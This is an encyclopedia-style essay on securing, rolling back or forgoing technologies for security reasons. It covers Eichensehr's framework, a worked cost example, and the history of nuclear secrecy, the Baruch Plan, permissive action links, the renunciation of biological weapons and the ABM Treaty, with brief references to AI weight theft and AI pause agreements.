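# Securing, rolling back or not building a technology when it raises security concerns

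## Three responses: secure it, roll it back, or do not build it

Governments, companies and scientists have three broad responses when they see a technology as a threat to security, either because they cannot protect it or because of the harm it could do. They can secure it, which means keeping it and reducing the chance that someone steals, misuses or sabotages it, or sets it off by accident. They can roll it back, which means giving up a capability they already have and returning to an earlier or weaker one. Or they can decide in advance not to build it. States have tried all three with nuclear weapons since 1945, and AI companies now choose among them when a model could have dangerous abilities.

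The clearest definitions come from computer security. In *Giving Up on Cybersecurity* (2016), the law professor Kristen Eichensehr collected cases in which people had stopped trusting their defences and retreated from a digital system. Eichensehr defined "technological regression" as rolling back a capability out of concern that nobody can properly secure it, and "technological arrest" as deliberately not developing one for security reasons. In both cases, the owner expects the defences to fail and the damage to be so bad that doing without the capability is better. An owner who is more hopeful about either the defences or the damage will secure the technology and carry on.

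### When the danger became known

In Eichensehr's terms, an owner who foresees the danger and stops has chosen not to build, while one who recognises it only after developing or deploying the technology, and then gives it up, has rolled back. Dick Cheney's doctor rolled back by ordering the wireless function of Cheney's heart implant switched off for fear of assassins. Film studios that keep their most coveted scripts on paper, in locked briefcases, have chosen not to build.

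The test is easy to apply when one owner has one device, but most technologies involve several parties. A laboratory invents something, a manufacturer or an army deploys it, and a hospital or a county adopts it. Each of them can stop while the others carry on. A county that refuses to buy electronic voting machines has, for its own purposes, chosen not to build, even if its neighbours have used the machines for years. Classifying a response therefore means looking at what the particular owner already had when the concern arose.

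A finished invention that nobody has deployed is hard to classify. Maas (2022), in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*, defined restraint as a decision to withhold indefinitely from the development, "or at least deployment", of a technology, which covers a working prototype that is never deployed. By Eichensehr's test, the owner of that prototype has rolled back, because the capability existed. Arms controllers draw the line later. *How to control?*, a chapter of a European online course on non-proliferation, divides the life of a weapon into four phases: developing the concept and technology, developing and demonstrating the system, producing and deploying it, and sustaining and disposing of it. "Preventive" arms control is any limit that takes hold before production and deployment. A missile that has flown in tests but never gone into production can therefore fall under preventive arms control,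 even though its owner is giving up an existing capability. This difference matters in practice because people who have built a working prototype know how to build another.

Technologies can also go unused for reasons other than restraint. Maas notes that electric cars had as large a share of the US market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and lost it largely because buyers found petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. Nobody gave up electric cars for security reasons. Still, observers probably overlook restraint more often than they see it where there was none. When a state drops a weapon because of the risk or the cost, they tend to assume later that the weapon would never have worked.

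### Keeping the old method as a backup

Eichensehr also described a milder choice, low-tech redundancy, which means keeping an older method as a backup while the newer one stays in use. The US Naval Academy again teaches navigation by the stars in case satellite navigation fails, while the Navy's ships still use satellites. This too is a way of giving up on security, in Eichensehr's sense, because the owner assumes the defences will fail at some point. But the owner keeps all the new system's benefits until they do.

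States that require electronic voting machines to print a paper record have added a backup, whereas New Mexico rolled back the technology by abandoning electronic voting and returning to paper ballots. In a later article, *Resilience for a Digital Age*, Citron and Eichensehr (2025) called regression and arrest "a more extreme approach" and preferred redundancy wherever networked technology brings large benefits.

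Better security makes a failure less likely, while a backup only limits the damage if one happens. A backup also needs upkeep and people who still know how to use it. Citron and Eichensehr count training staff in advance as a crucial part of the policy. An owner who has kept the old method working can also roll back later much more easily than one who has scrapped the equipment and lost the skills.

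### Open to attack, or dangerous in use

The word "security" covers two different worries. A technology may be open to attack or theft, like a voting machine that stops working properly when it is hacked. Or it may be dangerous because of what it lets people do when it works as intended, like a nerve agent. Eichensehr wrote about systems that are open to attack, while arms control deals mostly with things that are dangerous in use.

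For systems open to attack, specialists sort the possible losses under three headings: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US standards agency set out the official definitions in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004):

- A loss of confidentiality is the unauthorised disclosure of information, as when a thief copies customers' card numbers.
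- A loss of integrity is the unauthorised modification or destruction of information, as when an intruder alters vote totals.
- A loss of availability is the disruption of access to information or to a system, as when attackers flood a bank's website with traffic until customers cannot reach it.

NIST has agencies rate the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability separately as low, moderate or high, because a system may need strong protection against one loss and none against another. Its example is a power plant that supplies a military installation. The plant's live sensor readings don't need to be secret, but false or missing readings could cause severe or catastrophic harm, so integrity and availability both rate high. Restricting who can see the readings would therefore add no useful protection.

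Eichensehr considers a loss of integrity the worst of the three because it is hard to detect and, once found, casts doubt on everything else in the system. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel allegedly planted in Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, made centrifuges spin out of control while it sent the control room a recording of normal operation. The Iranians reportedly came to distrust their instruments so much that they improvised a low-tech backup, posting people inside the plant to radio back what they saw.

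A paper backup helps protect availability and integrity, because the paper copy is still there if the digital record disappears or someone tampers with it. It does nothing for confidentiality, because a thief who steals the digital file still has it. Rolling back or not building can also protect confidentiality, because hackers can't steal a file over a network if it isn't on one. However, this has to happen before the theft, since deleting a file that has already been stolen removes only the owner's copy.

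Many technologies that are dangerous in use are dual-use, which in arms control and export control commonly means that they have both civilian and military uses. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), for example, applies it to any technology with a good primary purpose and a harmful use that its developers did not intend. Securing a dual-use technology means telling good users from bad ones, which is harder than keeping everybody out. Giving it up also protects the owner only in part. A country that destroys its nerve gas no longer risks an accident or theft at its own depots, but other countries' gas can still kill its citizens. By contrast, a hospital that disconnects its drug pumps from the network removes the danger to its patients from remote hackers.

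In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could single out harmful technologies. He argued that the parts of technology and science are so intertwined that only stopping all technological progress would work, and that secrecy would last only "perhaps half a decade". This is a serious objection to suppressing a whole branch of science, but it has less force against a decision about a particular device. Maas lists radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and many other projects that governments abandoned or never began, and nuclear physics continued without them.

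The two worries can apply to the same technology. A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, exploits a gap in the owner's defences and may then use the model to attack somebody else. NIST still separated the two problems in a draft AI security guide of December 2025, with one area of work for securing AI systems and another for thwarting attacks that use AI. That seems right, since a customer can still use a perfectly guarded model to do harm.

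### Restraint chosen, agreed and imposed

When a danger depends partly on what others do, it matters who holds back. A state can hold back on its own, agree with its rivals that they will all hold back, or try to keep others from having the technology.

The main advantage of holding back alone is that it needs nobody's consent. It can also lead to a treaty, and *How to control?* credits unilateral steps with making many later negotiations possible. The usual criticism is that an opponent may exploit the restraint. Opponents also have reason to doubt the motive, since a state may stop a programme because it has run out of money, met a technical obstacle or wants time to catch up.

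Most people use "arms control" to mean agreement between rivals. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the classic account in 1961, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They wrote that the military relation between potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", because both sides want to avoid an unwanted war, limit the cost and risk of the arms race, and limit the violence if war comes. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron". The dispute is mostly about the word, as the same entry accepts that one state may disarm a little in the hope that another will follow. The strict usage is still reasonable, because a state that holds back alone changes only its own behaviour, and the danger it fears may come from someone else's.

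Imposed restraint ranges from sanctions to air strikes, but its most common form is refusing to sell. For the seller, an export ban is a way of securing a technology, because the seller keeps it and tries to stop others from misusing it. Under the US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), one purpose of American export controls is to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. That purpose does not commit the United States to do without the items itself. The buyer did not choose restraint, so it has no reason to go without the technology for longer than it must.

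Refusal can now extend to rental as well as sale, as US restrictions on advanced chips show. Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, data centres that use advanced American-controlled chips need a licence before they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, among other places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that local analysts expected some loss of access to advanced computing and thought that demand for cheap AI services could speed the move to domestic chips.

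Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, reviewed American and international controls during and after the Cold War. They concluded that post-Cold War efforts to deny dual-use technology had slowed determined buyers but rarely stopped them, and had pushed them to develop their own. Buyers can also turn to other sellers. RAND's *Arms Proliferation Policy* warns that if the major arms suppliers do not agree, buyers can get around American restraint, to the benefit of America's competitors. Export officials use the term "foreign availability" for whether a buyer refused by one country can find an equivalent elsewhere. An export ban therefore delays buyers, and its value depends on how long the delay lasts and how the seller uses it.

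### A worked example

These invented numbers illustrate how the choices interact. A new system is worth 100 to its owner. It costs 30 to develop and 15 to secure, and once secured it still has a 10% chance of a compromise that costs 600, an expected loss of 60. The old system is worth 60 and has a 2% chance of the same loss, an expected loss of 12. An owner who has already moved to the new system must pay 20 to switch back.

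Before development, building and securing the new system yields 100 − 30 − 15 − 60 = −5, while keeping the old one yields 60 − 12 = 48. After development, the 30 spent on it cannot be recovered, so it is left out of the calculation. Securing the new system then yields 100 − 15 − 60 = 25, and rolling back yields 60 − 12 − 20 = 28.

Now suppose that the same spending on security cuts the chance of a compromise to 5%. Suppose also, as a separate change, that a rival builds the system anyway, and that anyone without it loses 40.

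| Situation | Secure the new system | Keep or return to the old one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before development, 10% chance | −5 | 48 |
| After development, 10% chance | 25 | 28 |
| Before development, 5% chance | 25 | 48 |
| After development, 5% chance | 55 | 28 |
| Before development, 10% chance, rival builds | −5 | 8 |
| Before development, 5% chance, rival builds | 25 | 8 |
| After development, 10% chance, rival builds | 25 | −12 |

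The old system's advantage depends heavily on when the decision is made. At a 10% chance of compromise, it is ahead by 53 before development and by only 3 afterwards. The danger is the same in both cases. The difference of 50 comes from the 30 already spent and the 20 it costs to go back.

How well the owner can defend the system matters most once the system exists. Halving the risk turns a narrow case for rolling back into a clear case for keeping the system, 55 against 28, but building still loses to not building, 25 to 48. The break-even points also differ. An owner deciding in advance should build only if security can bring the chance of a compromise below about 1.2%, while an owner who already has the system should keep it at anything below 9.5%. For the wide range of technologies between those two figures, an owner can consistently decide against building the system but keep it if it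 already exists.

The example makes early decisions look better than they are in practice, because the owner in it already knows the odds. The case for stopping is hardest to prove early, when stopping would cost the least. Gallagher and colleagues point out that technologies in early development are in some ways easier to control, but that what they will be able to do is less certain, which makes it harder to get people to agree on the costs and benefits of controls.

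A backup can beat both of the main options. Suppose that after development, with the risk still at 10%, the owner spends 10 on a low-tech backup that halves the loss from a compromise, from 600 to 300. The new system then yields 100 − 15 − 10 − 30 = 45, compared with 28 from rolling back. This works only if a backup can reduce the loss. If the 600 is the loss from a stolen secret, it can't, and the 10 is wasted.

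When a rival builds the technology, the value of keeping the old system falls from 48 to 8, and the value of rolling back falls from 28 to −12. At a 10% risk, an owner who has not started should still hold back, because keeping the old system is worth 8 and building is worth −5. "They will build it anyway" justifies building only if the owner can defend the system well enough for it to be worth having, which here means getting the risk below about 7.8%. If the technology is dangerous in use, the example overstates the value of building, because some of the harm from a rival's copy, or from one more copy, may fall on everybody.

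The table also shows why rivals might want an agreement. Suppose each can get the risk down to 5%. If both build, each ends up with 25, and if both hold back, each has 48. With these figures, building alone also brings just 25, so neither would cheat on a pact it trusted. The only reason to build would be fear that the other side will. But being the sole owner of a powerful technology usually brings an additional advantage. If that advantage exceeds 23, each side does better by building secretly while the other holds back, so the pact needs a way for each to verify that the other is complying.

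Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked through this harder case for a pause in AI development between two leading powers. Gan found that a country that pauses alone is exposed, while both countries benefit if both pause, though each still has an incentive to advance in secret. The pause can hold if inspections strict enough to discourage cheating cost each country no more than it gains from the pause, a gain of 23 each in Gan's example. Even then, both countries may race, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

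## 1945 to 1968: secrecy, locks and nuclear weapons left unbuilt

In 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and it first tried to secure the bomb by keeping others from learning how to make one. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, hid even basic science. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that the discovery of plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb, was kept secret.

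Congress made the wartime practice permanent with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, enacted that August, which created a category called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that releases the energy), and using that material to generate power. This data was restricted unless a new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Lawyers later called such information "born secret" because no official had to mark it secret first.

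Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be executed if the jury recommended it. Contractors could not give employees access to the data until the FBI had investigated each employee's character, associations and loyalty. The Atomic Energy Commission owned all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. Americans could not exchange information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

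That ban applied to allies too. Britain had sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, but it was cut off and went on to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Congress had loosened the ban slightly in *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some restricted data to go to other nations.

### What the spies took

By the time Congress passed the act, the most important secrets had leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given Soviet agents a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

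Stolen designs were useful only to people who could understand them. According to a Wilson Center account of the Soviet atomic spy networks, Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific head, drew up the requests for information, and until August 1945, when a few colleagues joined him, only he could judge what Fuchs and the other spies sent back. The programme still had to find uranium, build reactors and acquire tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Espionage probably saved it a year or two, but would have done much less for a country without physicists of Kurchatov's ability.

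Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, predicted in September 1944 that the country's nuclear lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It lasted four years from Hiroshima. Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, objected more fundamentally to relying on secrecy. In Summerscales's account, he argued that nobody can hide facts of nature for long, and that trying to do so would only encourage the Soviets to build a bomb in secret.

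### Taking the dangerous work out of national hands

Secrecy could only gain time, and in March 1946 a board of consultants to the State Department proposed how to use it. The proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the appointing committee and the board. The board started by looking for a way to ban the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail.

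Their main reason was rivalry between nations. Producing nuclear power and making a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so a country with its own nuclear plants could turn them to making weapons. Each country would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first. Inspection would also be very hard. Inspectors at a national plant would have to work out how its owners meant to use the product. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. They would need to know as much as the people they were watching, but few good scientists would want a career in policing.

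The board proposed giving the dangerous work to an international Atomic Development Authority and making it illegal for anyone else to do it. It counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissionable material, or building the weapon.

| Activity | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority only |
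| Enriching uranium | The Authority only |
| Making and separating plutonium | The Authority only |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Nations, under licence, with frequent visits |
| Small research reactors | Nations, under licence, with little inspection |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Nations and private users |

"Denatured" fuel contained an additive that made it unsuitable for bombs unless somebody removed the additive, which the board thought would take a large effort. The Authority would own this fuel and lease it out. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. But dangerous reactors produced the fuel for safe ones, and every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor.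 The Authority would therefore have to keep control of about half of all atomic power.

This arrangement would make the inspectors' job much easier. They would no longer have to judge motives, because any uranium mine the Authority did not run would be illegal, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The Authority's engineers would also work in the mines and plants every day, and would learn more there than visiting police could.

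The board did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its plants against the country they stood in, so it proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations. If one country seized those on its soil, others would have the same on theirs. This was an unusual way to secure a technology, because it accepted that a seizure might happen and tried to keep the country from gaining an advantage by it.

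Some of the board's technical assumptions proved wrong. By the 1950s geologists had found that uranium was much more plentiful than the board believed, which Summerscales says made control of the mines unworkable. The board also doubted that people would ever reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on Earth, but the United States did so in a bomb six years later. That mistake mattered less, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered both.

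### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and veteran presidential adviser, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the board's design but added penalties for violations. In his speech of June 14, 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he asked for immediate and certain penalties for illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, since a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

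The plan would take effect in stages. The Authority would first survey and take control of uranium and thorium, then take over the production plants, and the United States would release more information at each step. The United States would not stop making bombs, dispose of those it had or hand over its remaining know-how until the whole system was working, with penalties in place.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months, and then discuss how to enforce the ban. The Security Council would deal with violators, with the veto intact.

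The United States objected that it would have to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. American officials were also relying on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe while their own army was going home. The Soviet Union objected that Baruch's sequence of steps left the United States armed while everyone else opened their mines and gave up their programmes. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. The veto mattered to the Soviet government because most members of the United Nations were closer to the United States, and an international authority without a veto could look much like an American authority.

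The Soviet position on inspection softened between July and November. In July, Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. One of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers later warned that the country appeared to oppose verification altogether. Drawing on Stalin's files, the historian David Holloway found in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system.

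This was probably not a real opening. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policy without "any interference or control from the outside", as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council and went no further.

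Oppenheimer thought the United States shared the blame. In Summerscales's account, he called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and believed Washington should have approached the Soviet leaders directly. Dropping the penalties clause, which certainly made refusal easier, probably would not have saved the plan, because neither government would accept being the more vulnerable side during the transition. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones.

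Governments eventually agreed on something close to the arrangement that the board had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear plants that nations own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted such inspections, while five kept theirs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that this treaty succeeded where Baruch had failed because, by the 1960s, each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons from spreading.

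### Coded locks

With no agreement to limit them, nuclear weapons multiplied and spread. By 1960 the United States had thousands in Europe, some of them assigned to allied forces. Members of Congress who toured the bases that winter found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft and very few Americans guarding them. An allied pilot, a rogue officer or an enemy who overran the base might be able to use one without the president's consent. Secrecy could not prevent this, because the danger came from people who already had the weapon.

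A permissive action link is a coded switch that blocks the electrical path for arming a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks for the weapons in NATO's commands in June 1962. Higher command keeps the code and sends it to the people holding the weapon only when it gives them permission to use it. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, and a thief who tried one every ten seconds would need about 14 hours on average, so later locks disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Designers also buried the switch deep inside the warhead to make it very hard to wire around.

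A lock of this kind does not stop a thief from taking the weapon apart for its plutonium. It also offers little protection in accidents such as a fire or a plane crash, for which engineers developed separate safety devices.

The locks made the weapons less ready for use. A locked weapon is useless if the code does not arrive, and a Soviet attack might have destroyed the headquarters or the radio links first. Commanders could guard against this by sending out the codes early in a crisis, but then the locks would be open when tensions were highest. The US Navy kept the locks off its missile submarines, which are hard to reach at sea, and relied on procedures that required several of the crew to act together. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had left the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros into the 1970s so that nothing could delay a launch.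 The Air Force has denied this. For the bombs in Europe, the locks were probably worth the loss of readiness, because the risk of misuse was unusually high and a short delay mattered less than it would for missiles that had to launch before an attack landed.

### Weapons that nobody deployed

Maas's survey of restraint, in Verfassungsblog, includes several nuclear weapons that governments considered and dropped. The main reason was usually that another weapon did the job better, though danger came up in the discussion of each.

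Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a 10,000-megaton weapon in 1954, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It had little military use. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so the weapon would flatten about 460 times as much ground as a one-megaton bomb, while 10,000 one-megaton bombs could flatten 10,000 times as much. Even at 6 kilotons per kilogram, close to the best that designers thought possible, Teller's device would have weighed around 1,700 tonnes, far more than any bomber could lift. When Teller described the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, one was shocked that it would contaminate the earth. Their chairman, Isidor Rabi, dismissed it as an advertising stunt. The project never had a customer, so it does not show whether the danger would have deterred one.

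The nuclear-powered cruise missile was developed much further. Project Pluto, which began in 1957, aimed to heat air in an unshielded reactor and push it out the back, so that a missile could fly at low altitude and at three times the speed of sound for as long as its operators wanted. Engineers ran a prototype engine in the Nevada desert in 1961 and a full-power one in 1964. The Pentagon cancelled the project a few weeks later, after spending about $260 million.

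The United States seems to have given up this missile mainly because it had a better alternative. By 1964 the Air Force had ballistic missiles that could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour and that no defence could stop. Maas counts the project among those abandoned over risks and treaty commitments. Danger and cost did make the decision easier, since the missile would have irradiated friendly countries on its way to the target and nobody had found a safe place to test one in flight. But the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests banned explosions, not flying reactors. Russia has since pursued the same idea, announcing a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018 and reporting a long test flight in October 2025.

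Radiological weapons, or "death dust", would have spread radioactive material over an area without a nuclear explosion. The US Army tested them in Utah between 1949 and 1952, mostly with radioactive tantalum, and the Soviet Union ran its own trials in the 1950s. The physics of radioactivity made them poor weapons. Intensely radioactive material decays quickly. Tantalum-182 loses half its activity in about 115 days, so only a ninth of a stockpile's strength would remain after a year. Longer-lived material gives off less radiation per gram. Both kinds needed heavy shielding in storage and transport, and making them took up reactor capacity that could have produced plutonium for bombs.

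The hydrogen bomb removed the remaining case for weapons that spread radioactive dust, because its fallout could contaminate a large area without a separate stock of dust to make, store or deliver. In March 1954, a single American test in the Pacific spread dangerous fallout over some 7,000 square miles of ocean and islands.

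## 1969 to 1979: renouncing biological weapons, missile defence and plutonium fuel

Teller's giant bomb and the nuclear-powered missile never entered service, but in the 1970s the United States gave up things it already had or had nearly finished: a stock of germ weapons, most of a missile defence system, and a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Biologists also stopped some experiments they had only just learned to do.

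| Decision | What people gave up | Main worry | How others could check | Who followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 and 1972 | An American arsenal, then all such weapons | Cheap weapons of mass killing | No inspections | Over 180 states joined the treaty, but the Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Nationwide defences | A faster arms race | Satellites | Both superpowers, until 2002 |
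| Plutonium fuel, 1976 and 1977 | Commercial reprocessing in the US | Bombs made from reactor fuel | Inspectors, with difficulty | Few countries that had plants, but several that wanted them |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | A laboratory accident | Colleagues and funders | Apparently all the scientists asked |

### Germ weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or other living agents to spread disease. The country had been developing them since the Second World War. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in Public Papers of the Presidents, Nixon warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. The Defense Department would plan how to dispose of the stocks,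 and future research would be limited to defensive work, such as developing vaccines.

This rollback did not eliminate everything the programme had learned. The National Security Council's classified order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), still allowed research into the offensive side of biological agents where defence required it. That exception is hard to avoid, because testing a vaccine against a weapon means having some idea of what the weapon would do. Because of it, an outsider may see much the same work in a defensive laboratory as in an offensive one.

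Under the same order, the United States kept its chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. Biological weapons were easier for the military to give up because they take days to make anyone ill, their effect depends on the weather, and some could infect the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons for threatening whole cities, and Nixon told the speechwriter William Safire that it would respond to a biological attack with those.

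American officials were not entirely candid about the military value of germ weapons. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Jonathan Tucker pointed out that secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a mass scale. He found it plausible that officials feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon renounced the weapons to try to persuade poorer countries that they were not worth having. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, so the United States had much to lose if a cheap substitute spread. Tucker also thought the Vietnam War had probably played a part, since the government was being heavily criticised for using toxic herbicides there.

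Nixon also backed a British draft treaty. Only Canada had supported it until then, according to his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). The draft became the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them.

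The rule therefore depends on purpose. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for bombs, and a few kilograms of a suitable agent can be enough for an attack. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan had avoided this problem by outlawing national plants, but the Biological Weapons Convention could not do the same without banning much of medicine and brewing. The convention also provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

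The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traced the programme to 1928 and dated the decision to start a second, much larger phase to between 1969 and 1971. Scientists in the second phase were to use the new methods of genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover.

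The Soviet government's papers on the decision are still secret, so its motives must partly be inferred. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and Zilinskas argues that scientists used the military's interest to get money for genetic engineering. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a covert American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a clandestine germ weapons programme. The campaign may have contributed to the decision by reinforcing a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. If so, American intelligence undermined the main benefit of publicly renouncing the weapons, which was to show other countries that they did not need their own.

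In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit. Defectors revealed the scale of the weapons programme only in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the convention.

The Soviet cheating did not make the American decision a mistake. The United States decided to stop before there was a treaty, and a biological arsenal would have done little to protect Americans from Soviet germs. But the convention falsely reassured other countries, and Nixon's promise that intelligence agencies would watch for cheating was a poor substitute for inspection.

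CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, but its members have still not agreed on a way to verify it. Negotiations on a binding protocol started in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, according to the same report. A working group set up in 2022 has its last scheduled session from December 7 to 11, 2026, and is to report to a review conference in 2027. By the end of August, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). On verification, though, CBW Events reported early in 2026 that the consensus was for the 2027 conference to set up another working group.

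### A defence that invites more missiles

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radar to track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. A country may give one up because of its effect on a rival that relies on being able to strike back, even though the system kills nobody unless somebody attacks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and one builds 100 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of stopping a warhead. If the rival attacks first with all its warheads, the interceptors stop 80 and 920 get through, so the defence is almost useless. But if the country with the interceptors attacks first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads, the rival has only 100 left to retaliate with. The interceptors stop 80 of those, and 20 get through.

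The rival will see that the system works best for a country that strikes first. To be sure of still landing 100 warheads in retaliation, it needs 180 to survive, and therefore 1,800 to begin with. It has to add 800 warheads to offset 100 interceptors. If half its warheads could survive a first strike, perhaps because they were on submarines, 160 more would be enough. Nobody can be sure how well interceptors work until a war, so the rival has reason to build extra warheads even against a defence that would fail.

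In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow, and American planners used it to justify putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile. In 1967 the United States proposed limits on missile defence. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at first rejected the idea that defensive weapons were the problem, but the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972.

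The treaty prohibited a nationwide defence and allowed each country two small ones, one for its capital and the other for a field of long-range missiles. Department of State (1972) set out the terms in a letter to the president:

- Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, within a radius of 150 kilometres.
- The centres of the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that they could not merge into a larger shield.
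- Neither country could develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.
- Neither could convert air defences to shoot down long-range missiles, or give other countries ABM systems or blueprints for them.

The treaty combined rolling back with not building. The United States had to dismantle a half-built site in Montana, and both countries gave up space-based interceptors, which neither yet had. The Soviet Union kept its missile defence around Moscow, and the United States could finish a site in North Dakota.

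Neither side allowed inspectors on its territory. Each would watch the other with satellites and other "national technical means", and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. This was feasible because defending a whole country requires enormous radars, which take years to build and are visible from space, as well as interceptors, which are fairly small and which a country might make secretly in a factory. The treaty therefore limited the number, location and power of the radars in great detail. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior.

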